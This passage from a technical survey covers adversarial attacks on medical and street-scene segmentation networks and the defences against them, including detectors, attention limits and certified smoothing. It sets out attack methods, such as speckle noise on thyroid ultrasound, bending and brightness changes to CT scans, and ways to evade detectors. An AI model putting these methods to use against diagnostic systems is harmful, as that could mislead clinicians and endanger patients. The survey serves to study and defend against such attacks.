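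The first thyroid attack strengthens speckle, the grainy texture of every ultrasound image, around the edge of the nodule. It searches, without using a gradient, for the version that lowers the Dice score most. The speckle changed some pixels by up to 69 levels, yet the attacked image remained very similar to the original (0.94 on a standard measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical). The second thyroid attack shifts the phase of the middle frequencies, which carry much of the tissue's texture.

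The speckle's effect varied widely, lowering Dice by 4 points on one nodule and by 78 on another. Dietrich and McShannon present the attack as realistic because it needs only the model's output. But the search scores each attempt against the radiologist's outline, which an outsider would not normally have. An attacker could use the model's original output instead, but Dietrich and McShannon did not test this. They also report no control with speckle that the search had not selected, so it is unclear how much of the loss any added speckle of that strength would have caused.

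On the MRI slices, a single-step attack with very faint noise roughly halved the Dice score of all four networks. A longer attack would probably do more damage. The networks were trained with a combination of Dice loss and focal loss. Wang and Xu found that noise computed with the same combination lowered Dice scores to between 47% and 62%, while noise computed with cross-entropy lowered them to between 38% and 46%. The combination may have worked less well because focal loss gives little weight to pixels that the network labels correctly and confidently, which are the ones an attack still has to change.

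They also report that the two networks with an EfficientNet encoder, the most accurate design, were the most vulnerable. This was true when the noise was computed with the training loss or with focal loss alone, but not when it was computed with cross-entropy, which did more damage. With cross-entropy, one of the two lost the largest share of its Dice score (53%) and the other lost the smallest (43%).

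The CLIPSeg results are harder to trust because the attack that should have been stronger often did less damage. On skin lesions, 40 steps of PGD did less damage than a single step at every budget. On polyps, raising PGD's budget from 0.01 to 0.03 increased the Dice score from 71% to 79%, although any noise that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one. Even with a budget of 0.5, PGD left a Dice score of 83% on skin lesions. The attack was probably badly tuned, so these scores do not show that the model is robust on skin lesions.

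Budathoki and Dhakal suggest that greyscale images are more vulnerable because an attack on a colour image has to disrupt three channels at once. But both of their attacks change all three channels anyway, and the difference appears mainly with PGD. With a single-step attack at 0.03, the colour polyp images lost 21 points and the greyscale heart images lost 17. Budathoki and Dhakal also looked for a universal perturbation but did not find one.

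### Changes that could pass for anatomy

Noise of this kind is unlikely to occur by accident. Chen, Bentley and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning*, argued that attacks on medical models should instead look like differences between patients or scanners. (This is Liang Chen, not the Chen whose team added false pedestrians to street scenes.) Their attack bends the image slightly and adds a smooth change in brightness:

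x′ = bend(x, D) + V

D is how far each pixel moves, and V is how much its brightness changes. A generator network produces both for each scan. A second network is trained to distinguish altered scans from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic changes. Another part of the loss sets how much the segmentation should differ from the original, so the attacker can choose the amount of damage but not which organ's segmentation is affected.

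Chen and colleagues trained a U-Net on abdominal CT scans from 60 people and tested on scans from 75 others. They used the same U-Net to train the generator. The table gives Dice scores for one setting of the attack.

| Organ | Clean | Bending only | Brightness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | 80% | 70% | 68% | 54% |
| Kidneys | 95% | 82% | 88% | 60% |
| Liver | 95% | 75% | 50% | 11% |
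| Spleen | 95% | 70% | 47% | 17% |

For every organ, the two changes together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Changing the brightness did more damage than bending, except for the kidneys. Chen and colleagues explain that the training scans already contained organs in many positions, whereas the brightness changes introduced unfamiliar shadows.

Bending an image, unlike adding noise, makes the effect of an attack harder to measure. If the attack moves the edge of the liver, the correct outline moves too. The paper does not say whether the reference outlines were moved to match. If they were not, a network that traced the bent liver perfectly would still score lower. This problem cannot explain the damage from changing brightness alone, because that leaves every organ in place.

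The realism is also uncertain, because only the second network judged it, not a radiologist. If the altered scans are as realistic as intended, they would be more worrying for patient safety than noise, since a real scanner might produce similar images without an attacker. A doctor would also find the tampering harder to recognise.

### How much evidence is there for patches?

None of these studies computed a visible adversarial patch for a medical segmentation model or tested the idea from *IPatch* of hiding a dark patch in the empty margin of a scan.

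The closest result comes from the chest X-rays, where Bortsova and colleagues confined their noise to different parts of the image, with a budget of about 5. Noise within the receptive field of the heart's pixels still produced the symbol, but noise confined to a box around the heart did not, so the attack depended on changing the surroundings as well. That fits the finding that context carries an attack's influence, but it is only weak evidence about patches, whose pixels can change by any amount. The network's receptive field was only 184 pixels wide in a 512-pixel image, so a patch in a far corner could not have affected the heart's segmentation.

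Like a patch, CT-GAN freely replaces a small block of the scan. But it fills the block with realistic tissue that a radiologist would read the same way as a network would, rather than with a pattern computed to fool one network.

A physical patch would be most practical for skin photographs, where a sticker beside the lesion would appear in the picture. For a CT scan, the pattern would have to be made of materials that absorb X-rays to different degrees. An attacker who can edit the file has little reason to use a noticeable pattern, since faint noise works and is harder to see.

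### Medical defences and attackers who know about them

Park, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Robustification of Segmentation Models Against Adversarial Perturbations In Medical Imaging*, tried to detect adversarial noise by its frequencies. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Smooth areas appear as low frequencies and sharp edges as high ones, and adversarial noise tends to add high frequencies. The researchers trained a U-Net to reproduce the frequency spectra of clean brain MRI slices. The U-Net reproduces unfamiliar patterns badly, so the defence rejects any slice with a large reproduction error. A second network then cleans the slices that pass.

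On an equal mix of clean slices and slices attacked with DAG, the detector's average score was 98%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. It scored 91% on the images themselves, but only 53% on frequency pictures that had the low frequencies in the corners instead of the centre. Moving them to the centre rearranges the picture without adding information, so the detector's success depended heavily on how the data was presented.

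In the full test, Park and colleagues set the detector's threshold to reject no more than 5% of clean validation images. In a scan of 200 slices, that could still mean ten false alarms. They tested only one attack, DAG, which was not designed to avoid detection, though they claim that the defence works against any attack. An attacker who knew about the detector could add its error to the loss and look for noise that fools both networks.

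Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, built the defence into the network. A wavelet transform splits the image into a coarse version and fine horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. The network keeps the coarse version, adjusts the horizontal and vertical detail, and discards the diagonal detail, which they consider most sensitive to noise. It then adds the rebuilt image features to those of the original. The researchers also added random noise inside the network during training.

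For lung nodules in CT, PGD reduced an ordinary U-Net's Dice score from 86.7% to 37.6%, and the new network's from 87.3% to 69.5%. On liver tumours in MRI, the new network's score fell further, from 78.2% to 48.8%, while the U-Net's fell to 21.8%. On thyroid ultrasound, most of the benefit came from the training noise, which raised the score under attack from 50.2% to 62.8%. Adding the wavelet step then raised it only to 65.4%.

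With adversarial training added, the new network scored 87.1% on the attacked lung images, almost the same as its score on clean images without that training. Such a small loss calls for a stronger test. Lu and colleagues say only that they used PGD with a "standard" budget and step size, so readers can't tell how strong the attack was. They describe no attack designed for this defence. Their third attack, SSAH, concentrates its noise in the high frequencies, and the defence removes some of these.

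The thyroid study tested simpler defences, which blur the image or average the outputs for several altered copies. Against the speckle, these defences recovered between 8 and 10 of the 29 lost Dice points. Dietrich and McShannon computed the attacked images on the undefended model, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knew the defence could do better. Against the altered middle frequencies, no defence produced a significant improvement, even though the attack was not adapted to the defences. These frequencies also carry the tissue texture that the model needs, so a filter cannot simply remove them.

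## What can detect or withstand these attacks?

A defence can raise an alarm when an image has been attacked, or it can keep the labels correct despite the attack. Some detectors are almost perfect at recognising noise that changes the whole segmentation map, but one of them did little better than chance when the attack changed only part of the map. Adversarial training and image compression aim to keep the labels correct, but both looked much weaker under better tests. A few defences come with a proof. Against patches on everyday photographs, one such proof covers about 63% of pixels if the defence only has to raise an alarm, and 46%, for a smaller patch, if it has to keep the labels correct.

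### Comparing overlapping crops

Noise computed for a whole image relies on the context around each pixel, and cropping the image changes that context. Xiao and colleagues built a detector on this idea. It separately segments two overlapping square crops of the image and compares the labels where they overlap. The labels mostly agree if the image is clean, except along the outlines of objects. If the image was attacked, they disagree because the noise loses part of its effect in each crop.

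The squares are 512 pixels wide, and the second is shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction, so they overlap by 77% to 88%. The detector computes the mIoU between the two maps in the overlap and averages it over up to 50 random pairs. If the average falls below a threshold set on clean images, the detector reports an attack.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on street scenes from Cityscapes and BDD100K, against an attacker who knew the network's weights and added noise to the whole image. The attacks replaced the entire map with a cartoon cat, a single class or a street without cars. The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, where guessing gives 50%. With five or more pairs of crops, the AUC was 100% on Cityscapes and at least 98% on BDD100K.

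They also tested an attacker who knew the method. At every step, this attacker pushed the model's segmentations of the whole image and a set of random crops towards the matching parts of the false map. The noise could reach a root mean square of about 15 levels, and the attack ran for about 300 steps, three times as many as the ordinary attack needed on average. On Cityscapes, the AUC stayed at 99% or 100% with five or more pairs. On BDD100K, the lowest AUC with 50 pairs was 93%.

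An AUC does not measure how many attacks a detector catches at a usable threshold. For BDD100K, Xiao and colleagues report that with 50 pairs, the detector caught all of these adapted attacks at a threshold that accepted at least 95% of clean images. (They give 95% as the false positive rate, apparently by mistake.) If the detector rejected 5% of clean images, a camera taking 20 pictures a second would trigger an average of one false alarm per second.

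A simpler detector blurs the image and checks whether the segmentation map changes. It worked about as well as the crop-based one against ordinary attacks. But when the attacker knew about the blur and included it in the gradient calculation, the detector's AUC fell as low as 0%, meaning that blurring changed the map less for every attacked image than for any clean one.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the randomness of the crops, since the attacker cannot know which ones the detector will choose. But randomness alone is weak protection, because attacks that averaged over random changes removed most of the benefit of compression and blur in tests by Arnab and colleagues. The adapted attack on the crops also averages over random choices, but 300 steps may be too few to make the noise work in so many different crops.

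### Attacks that change only part of the map

Nakka and Salzmann later evaded the detector more easily, using local attacks that were not adapted to it. In these attacks, noise in one part of a street scene changes labels elsewhere. The table gives the range of AUC over four networks on Cityscapes. The "redrawn image" method generates a new picture from the predicted map and compares it with the original. The last column is for Nakka and Salzmann's own detector.

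| Where the noise is | What the attack changes | Overlapping crops | Redrawn image | Internal values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Whole map | 89–100% | 100% | 94–100% |
| One fixed rectangle | Whole map | 65–71% | 63–100% | 92–100% |
| All static things | Moving objects | 57–61% | 69–76% | 90–100% |
| A few blocks on static things | Moving objects | 50–59% | 65–82% | 87–100% |

When an attack hides only the cars, most labels in the shared area are still correct in both crops, so the maps agree. This cannot explain why comparing crops reached an AUC of only 65% against the fixed rectangle, which changed most of PSANet's labels. Many pairs of crops probably contained no part of the rectangle, so the network segmented both correctly. Comparing the crops' maps with the full image's map might have exposed that attack.

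The test may slightly understate how well crops work. Nakka and Salzmann made them 256 pixels wide, half the original width, and Xiao and colleagues had warned that small crops reduce accuracy even on clean images. But the small crops still worked well against noise over the whole image.

Nakka and Salzmann's detector examines the values inside the network instead of its output. For each layer, they computed the average values for every class on training images, and how much these values normally vary. The score at location j is

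C(xⱼ) = max over classes c of −(xⱼ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (xⱼ − μ_c)

Here xⱼ is the list of internal values at that location, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes the normal variation. The expression is the negative squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures distance in units of normal variation. A value 6 away from the average gives a squared distance of 9 if it usually varies by 2, but only 1 if it usually varies by 6. A low score means that the values at this location do not resemble those of any class.

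A small classifier then combines the scores from all layers to predict whether the attack changed the pixel's label. A second classifier uses the scores summed over the whole image to decide whether the image was attacked. The method needs only one pass through the segmentation network, whereas using 50 pairs of crops needs 100 passes.

It can also show where the labels are wrong, which matters when the noise is on a building and the missing car is on the road. Finding the wrong labels is harder than detecting the attack. The AUC for single pixels was between 82% and 98% for the local attacks, but only 67% and 68% on two networks when the noise covered the whole image.

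The classifiers learned from attacked images and were tested on only 20% of the data, which would be about 30 photographs for the attacks on moving objects. In the main experiments, no attacker tried to keep the internal values normal while changing the labels. An attacker could try this by adding the detector's score to the loss, so the figures above apply only to attackers who ignore the detector.

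### Limiting the influence of each location

A detector leaves the false map as it is. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* instead changes the network's attention, so that a patch has less influence on distant pixels. It replaces each attention score A with

A′ = ½ · ( A / (1 + |A|) + 1 ) · log( (N − 1) · T / (1 − T) )

where N is the number of locations and T is the largest weight that any of them may receive. The formula compresses all scores into the range from 0 to the value of the logarithm. With 1,024 locations and T = 0.3, that value is about 6.1. Even if one location has the highest possible score and all the others have the lowest, softmax gives it a weight of 30%.

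Compression also weakens more moderate attacks. If one location scores 7 and all others score 0, compression cuts its share of the weight from 52% in ordinary attention to 1.4%. However, the limit applies to each location separately, and a patch usually covers several. Ten locations with the highest score could together still take up to 81% of the weight.

The second change randomly discards half of the attention weights each time the network runs, so that a patch's influence sometimes disappears. On SegFormer, this lowered the match with the attacker's false map by less than three points, far less than limiting the weights did.

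The table shows the results of using both changes together against the 150-pixel patch that Yuan and colleagues used on ADE20K to compare models with and without attention.

| Network | Clean mIoU, before | Clean mIoU, after | Match with false map, before | Match with false map, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with an attention layer | 42.1% | 42.0% | 40.4% | 14.6% |
| Segmenter with ViT | 49.7% | 49.1% | 70.4% | 53.8% |
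| UPerNet with DeiT | 45.4% | 44.7% | 79.2% | 51.7% |
| SeMask with Swin | 49.4% | 48.6% | 30.6% | 18.3% |
| UPerNet with Swin | 47.6% | 46.8% | 22.8% | 14.3% |

The defence lowers scores on clean images by less than one point in every case. It also makes the output match the attacker's false map less closely, but the labels can still be wrong. On SegFormer, the attack cut pixel accuracy from 82% to 8%, and the defence raised it only to 14%.

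The defence helped more against an untargeted attack on Cityscapes with a smaller, 100-pixel-wide patch. SegFormer's mIoU under attack rose from 23.6% to 32.7%, and SeMask's from 37.8% to 51.0%. On clean images, both models scored 78% to 79%. An adversarially trained SegFormer did about as well under attack as the defended one, at 32.9%, but took roughly three times as long to train.

Yuan and colleagues also designed two attacks aimed at the attention weights. On the defended SegFormer, both produced a match of about 31% with the false map. The ordinary attack produced 34%, so the two new attacks were probably not the strongest possible. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, reached 39%.

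### Hiding every possible patch

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within stated limits, including attacks not yet invented. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) presented Demasked Smoothing in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. They believe it was the first certified defence for segmentation models against patches. It works with any segmentation network and needs no retraining.

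In its simpler form, *certified detection*, the attack may change the map, but it cannot change a certified label without causing an alarm. The method has four steps:

1. Make several copies of the image and cover a different vertical strip in each, so that at least one strip hides any patch up to a chosen size.
2. Fill each strip with an inpainting model, which guesses the missing content from the surroundings.
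3. Segment every filled copy.
4. Compare these maps with the map of the original image. Raise an alarm at every pixel where they do not all agree.

Suppose the image is 1,000 pixels wide and the patch is at most 100 pixels wide. If the strips are 200 pixels wide and each begins 101 pixels after the previous one, nine copies are enough. A patch that extends past the right edge of the first strip begins at pixel 102 or later, and the second strip begins at pixel 102. Wider strips would reduce the number of copies, but the inpainting model would have to fill in more of the image.

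The proof starts with a pixel that passes the comparison on the clean image, meaning that all the copies and the original give it the same label, say "road". Wherever a patch is then added, one strip hides it completely, so that copy is unchanged and still gives "road". If the patch changes the pixel's label in the full image to "building", the two maps differ and the alarm goes off. So if there is no alarm, the label must still be "road".

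The argument holds only if the pixel passes on the clean image, and a user who receives only an attacked image cannot check this. Without that condition, the lack of an alarm shows only that the label agrees with the network's output after inpainting, and the inpainting may have removed a real object.

### Keeping the right label

*Certified recovery* gives a stronger guarantee, that the label itself stays the same. To achieve this, Yatsura and colleagues cover most of the image in every copy instead of a single strip. They divide the image into columns as wide as the largest patch and make five copies, each showing every fifth column, so that each column is visible in exactly one copy. The inpainting model fills in the rest, and each pixel gets the label that most of the five resulting segmentation maps give it.

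A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two of the five copies. If all five gave the pixel the same label before the attack, at least three still do, so the label keeps its majority. In general, if a patch can affect T copies, the proof requires at least 2T + 1 copies.

Recovery also works on an image that may already contain a patch. If all five copies of the attacked image agree, no single patch could change the result. Putting the original pixels back amounts to applying another patch in the same place, so the clean image must get the same label.

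This defense reduces accuracy because each copy shows only about a fifth of the picture. The table gives results for BEiT-B, a transformer, on 2,000 everyday scenes from ADE20K.

| Measure | Detection, patch of 1% of the image | Recovery, patch of 0.5% of the image |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU on clean images | 53.1% | 24.9% |
| Pixels certified and correct | 63.6% | 46.2% |
| Certified share of the average class | 32.6% | 13.0% |
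| Certified share of the average large class | 57.3% | 41.3% |
| Correct pixels that raise a false alarm | 20.0% | – |

Detection leaves the network's map unchanged, so it does not reduce accuracy. Recovery replaces that map with the majority map and halves the mIoU. On COCO-Stuff, another collection of everyday photographs, PSPNet's certified and correct share was 47% for detection and 30% for recovery.

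The figures of 63% and 46% make the defence look better than it is, because walls, skies and roads fill most of each scene. For recovery, the proof covers on average only 13% of a class's pixels. In one comparison, Yatsura and colleagues used masks that left only a narrow column visible and painted the rest black. The network labelled most of the result as wall and had an mIoU of only 0.4%, yet 28% of pixels still counted as certified and correct.

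### What the proof does not cover

False alarms would make certified detection hard to use automatically. One in five correctly labelled pixels raises an alarm on clean images, so a system that stopped at any alarm would stop at almost every image. An operator would need a rule for which alarms matter, and the proof would then cover only those alarms.

The user must also set the largest patch size in advance. On 200 ADE20K images, detection scores stayed high for patches of up to 5% of the image, while recovery gradually worsened as the patch grew to 2%. The proof doesn't apply to a patch that sticks out on both sides of every strip, as a long, low banner may do even if it covers no more area than a square patch.

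A single strip can likewise fail to cover two patches that are far apart, so the detection method above does not handle them. The recovery method can handle them if the number of copies increases to 2NT + 1 for N patches. Two patches with vertical columns require nine copies, each showing about a ninth of the picture. In an example with two patches, each only 0.1% of the image, 42% of ADE20K pixels were certified and correct.

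No method of this kind can protect an object that the patch covers completely. Small objects are therefore the hardest to certify, including many that an attacker might want to hide, such as a distant pedestrian or a small tumour.

The defence also depends heavily on the inpainting. With another network, Swin, Yatsura and colleagues left the covered areas black instead of inpainting them, and the certified and correct share fell from 63% to 21% for detection and from 47% to 19% for recovery. The inpainting model was trained on photographs of places. Vertical strips worked better than horizontal ones, which they attribute to most of the pictures having a horizon, so that a vertical strip shows some of everything from ground to sky. Satellite images have no horizon, and an inpainting model might replace a covered tumour with healthy tissue, so these percentages may not hold for satellite or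 medical images.

Speed is another obstacle. Running detection on the 2,000 ADE20K images took five graphics cards about two hours, or 3.6 seconds per image. That may be fast enough for a satellite archive or a hospital scan, but not for a moving car.

### A proof against faint noise

Demasked Smoothing does not help against noise over the whole image, because every copy would still contain some of it. *Randomised smoothing* covers that case. As Yatsura and colleagues note, Marc Fischer, Baader and Vechev applied it to segmentation in 2021. (This is a third Fischer, after Volker and Asja.)

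The method adds strong random noise to many copies of the image, segments each copy and counts the labels at every pixel. If a statistical test shows that one label's probability is above a chosen threshold τ, such as 75%, the pixel receives that label. Otherwise the method *abstains* and leaves the pixel unlabelled. At a 75% threshold, a pixel with 97 votes for road and 3 for pavement is labelled road, while one with a 60–40 split gets no label. Abstentions are most likely along outlines and on small objects, where random noise easily changes the result.

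The guarantee is that no added noise with a total size below R can change the label, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

Here σ is the strength of the random noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The attack's total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A small attack can shift the probabilities only slightly because the random noise largely masks it, so a label that starts above 75% keeps its majority.

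This guarantee is statistical, since the method estimates the probabilities from a limited number of copies. An image of 1024 by 512 pixels has 524,288 labels, so an error rate of 0.1% per pixel could produce about 500 false guarantees. Certifying the whole map at once requires a much stricter test at each pixel, which means more abstentions or more copies.

With σ = 64 levels and τ = 75%, R is about 43 levels. The guarantee then covers a change of up to 43 levels in a single colour value, or only 0.03 of a level in each of the 1.57 million colour values of such an image. Noise of a quarter of a level everywhere is seven times too large for the guarantee, and noise at ε = 8 is more than 200 times too large. Raising τ to 95% increases R to about 105 levels but leaves more pixels blank. Raising σ also increases R but makes the copies harder to segment. The guarantee doesn't cover a patch either,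 because turning a single black pixel white is a change with a total size of 442 levels.
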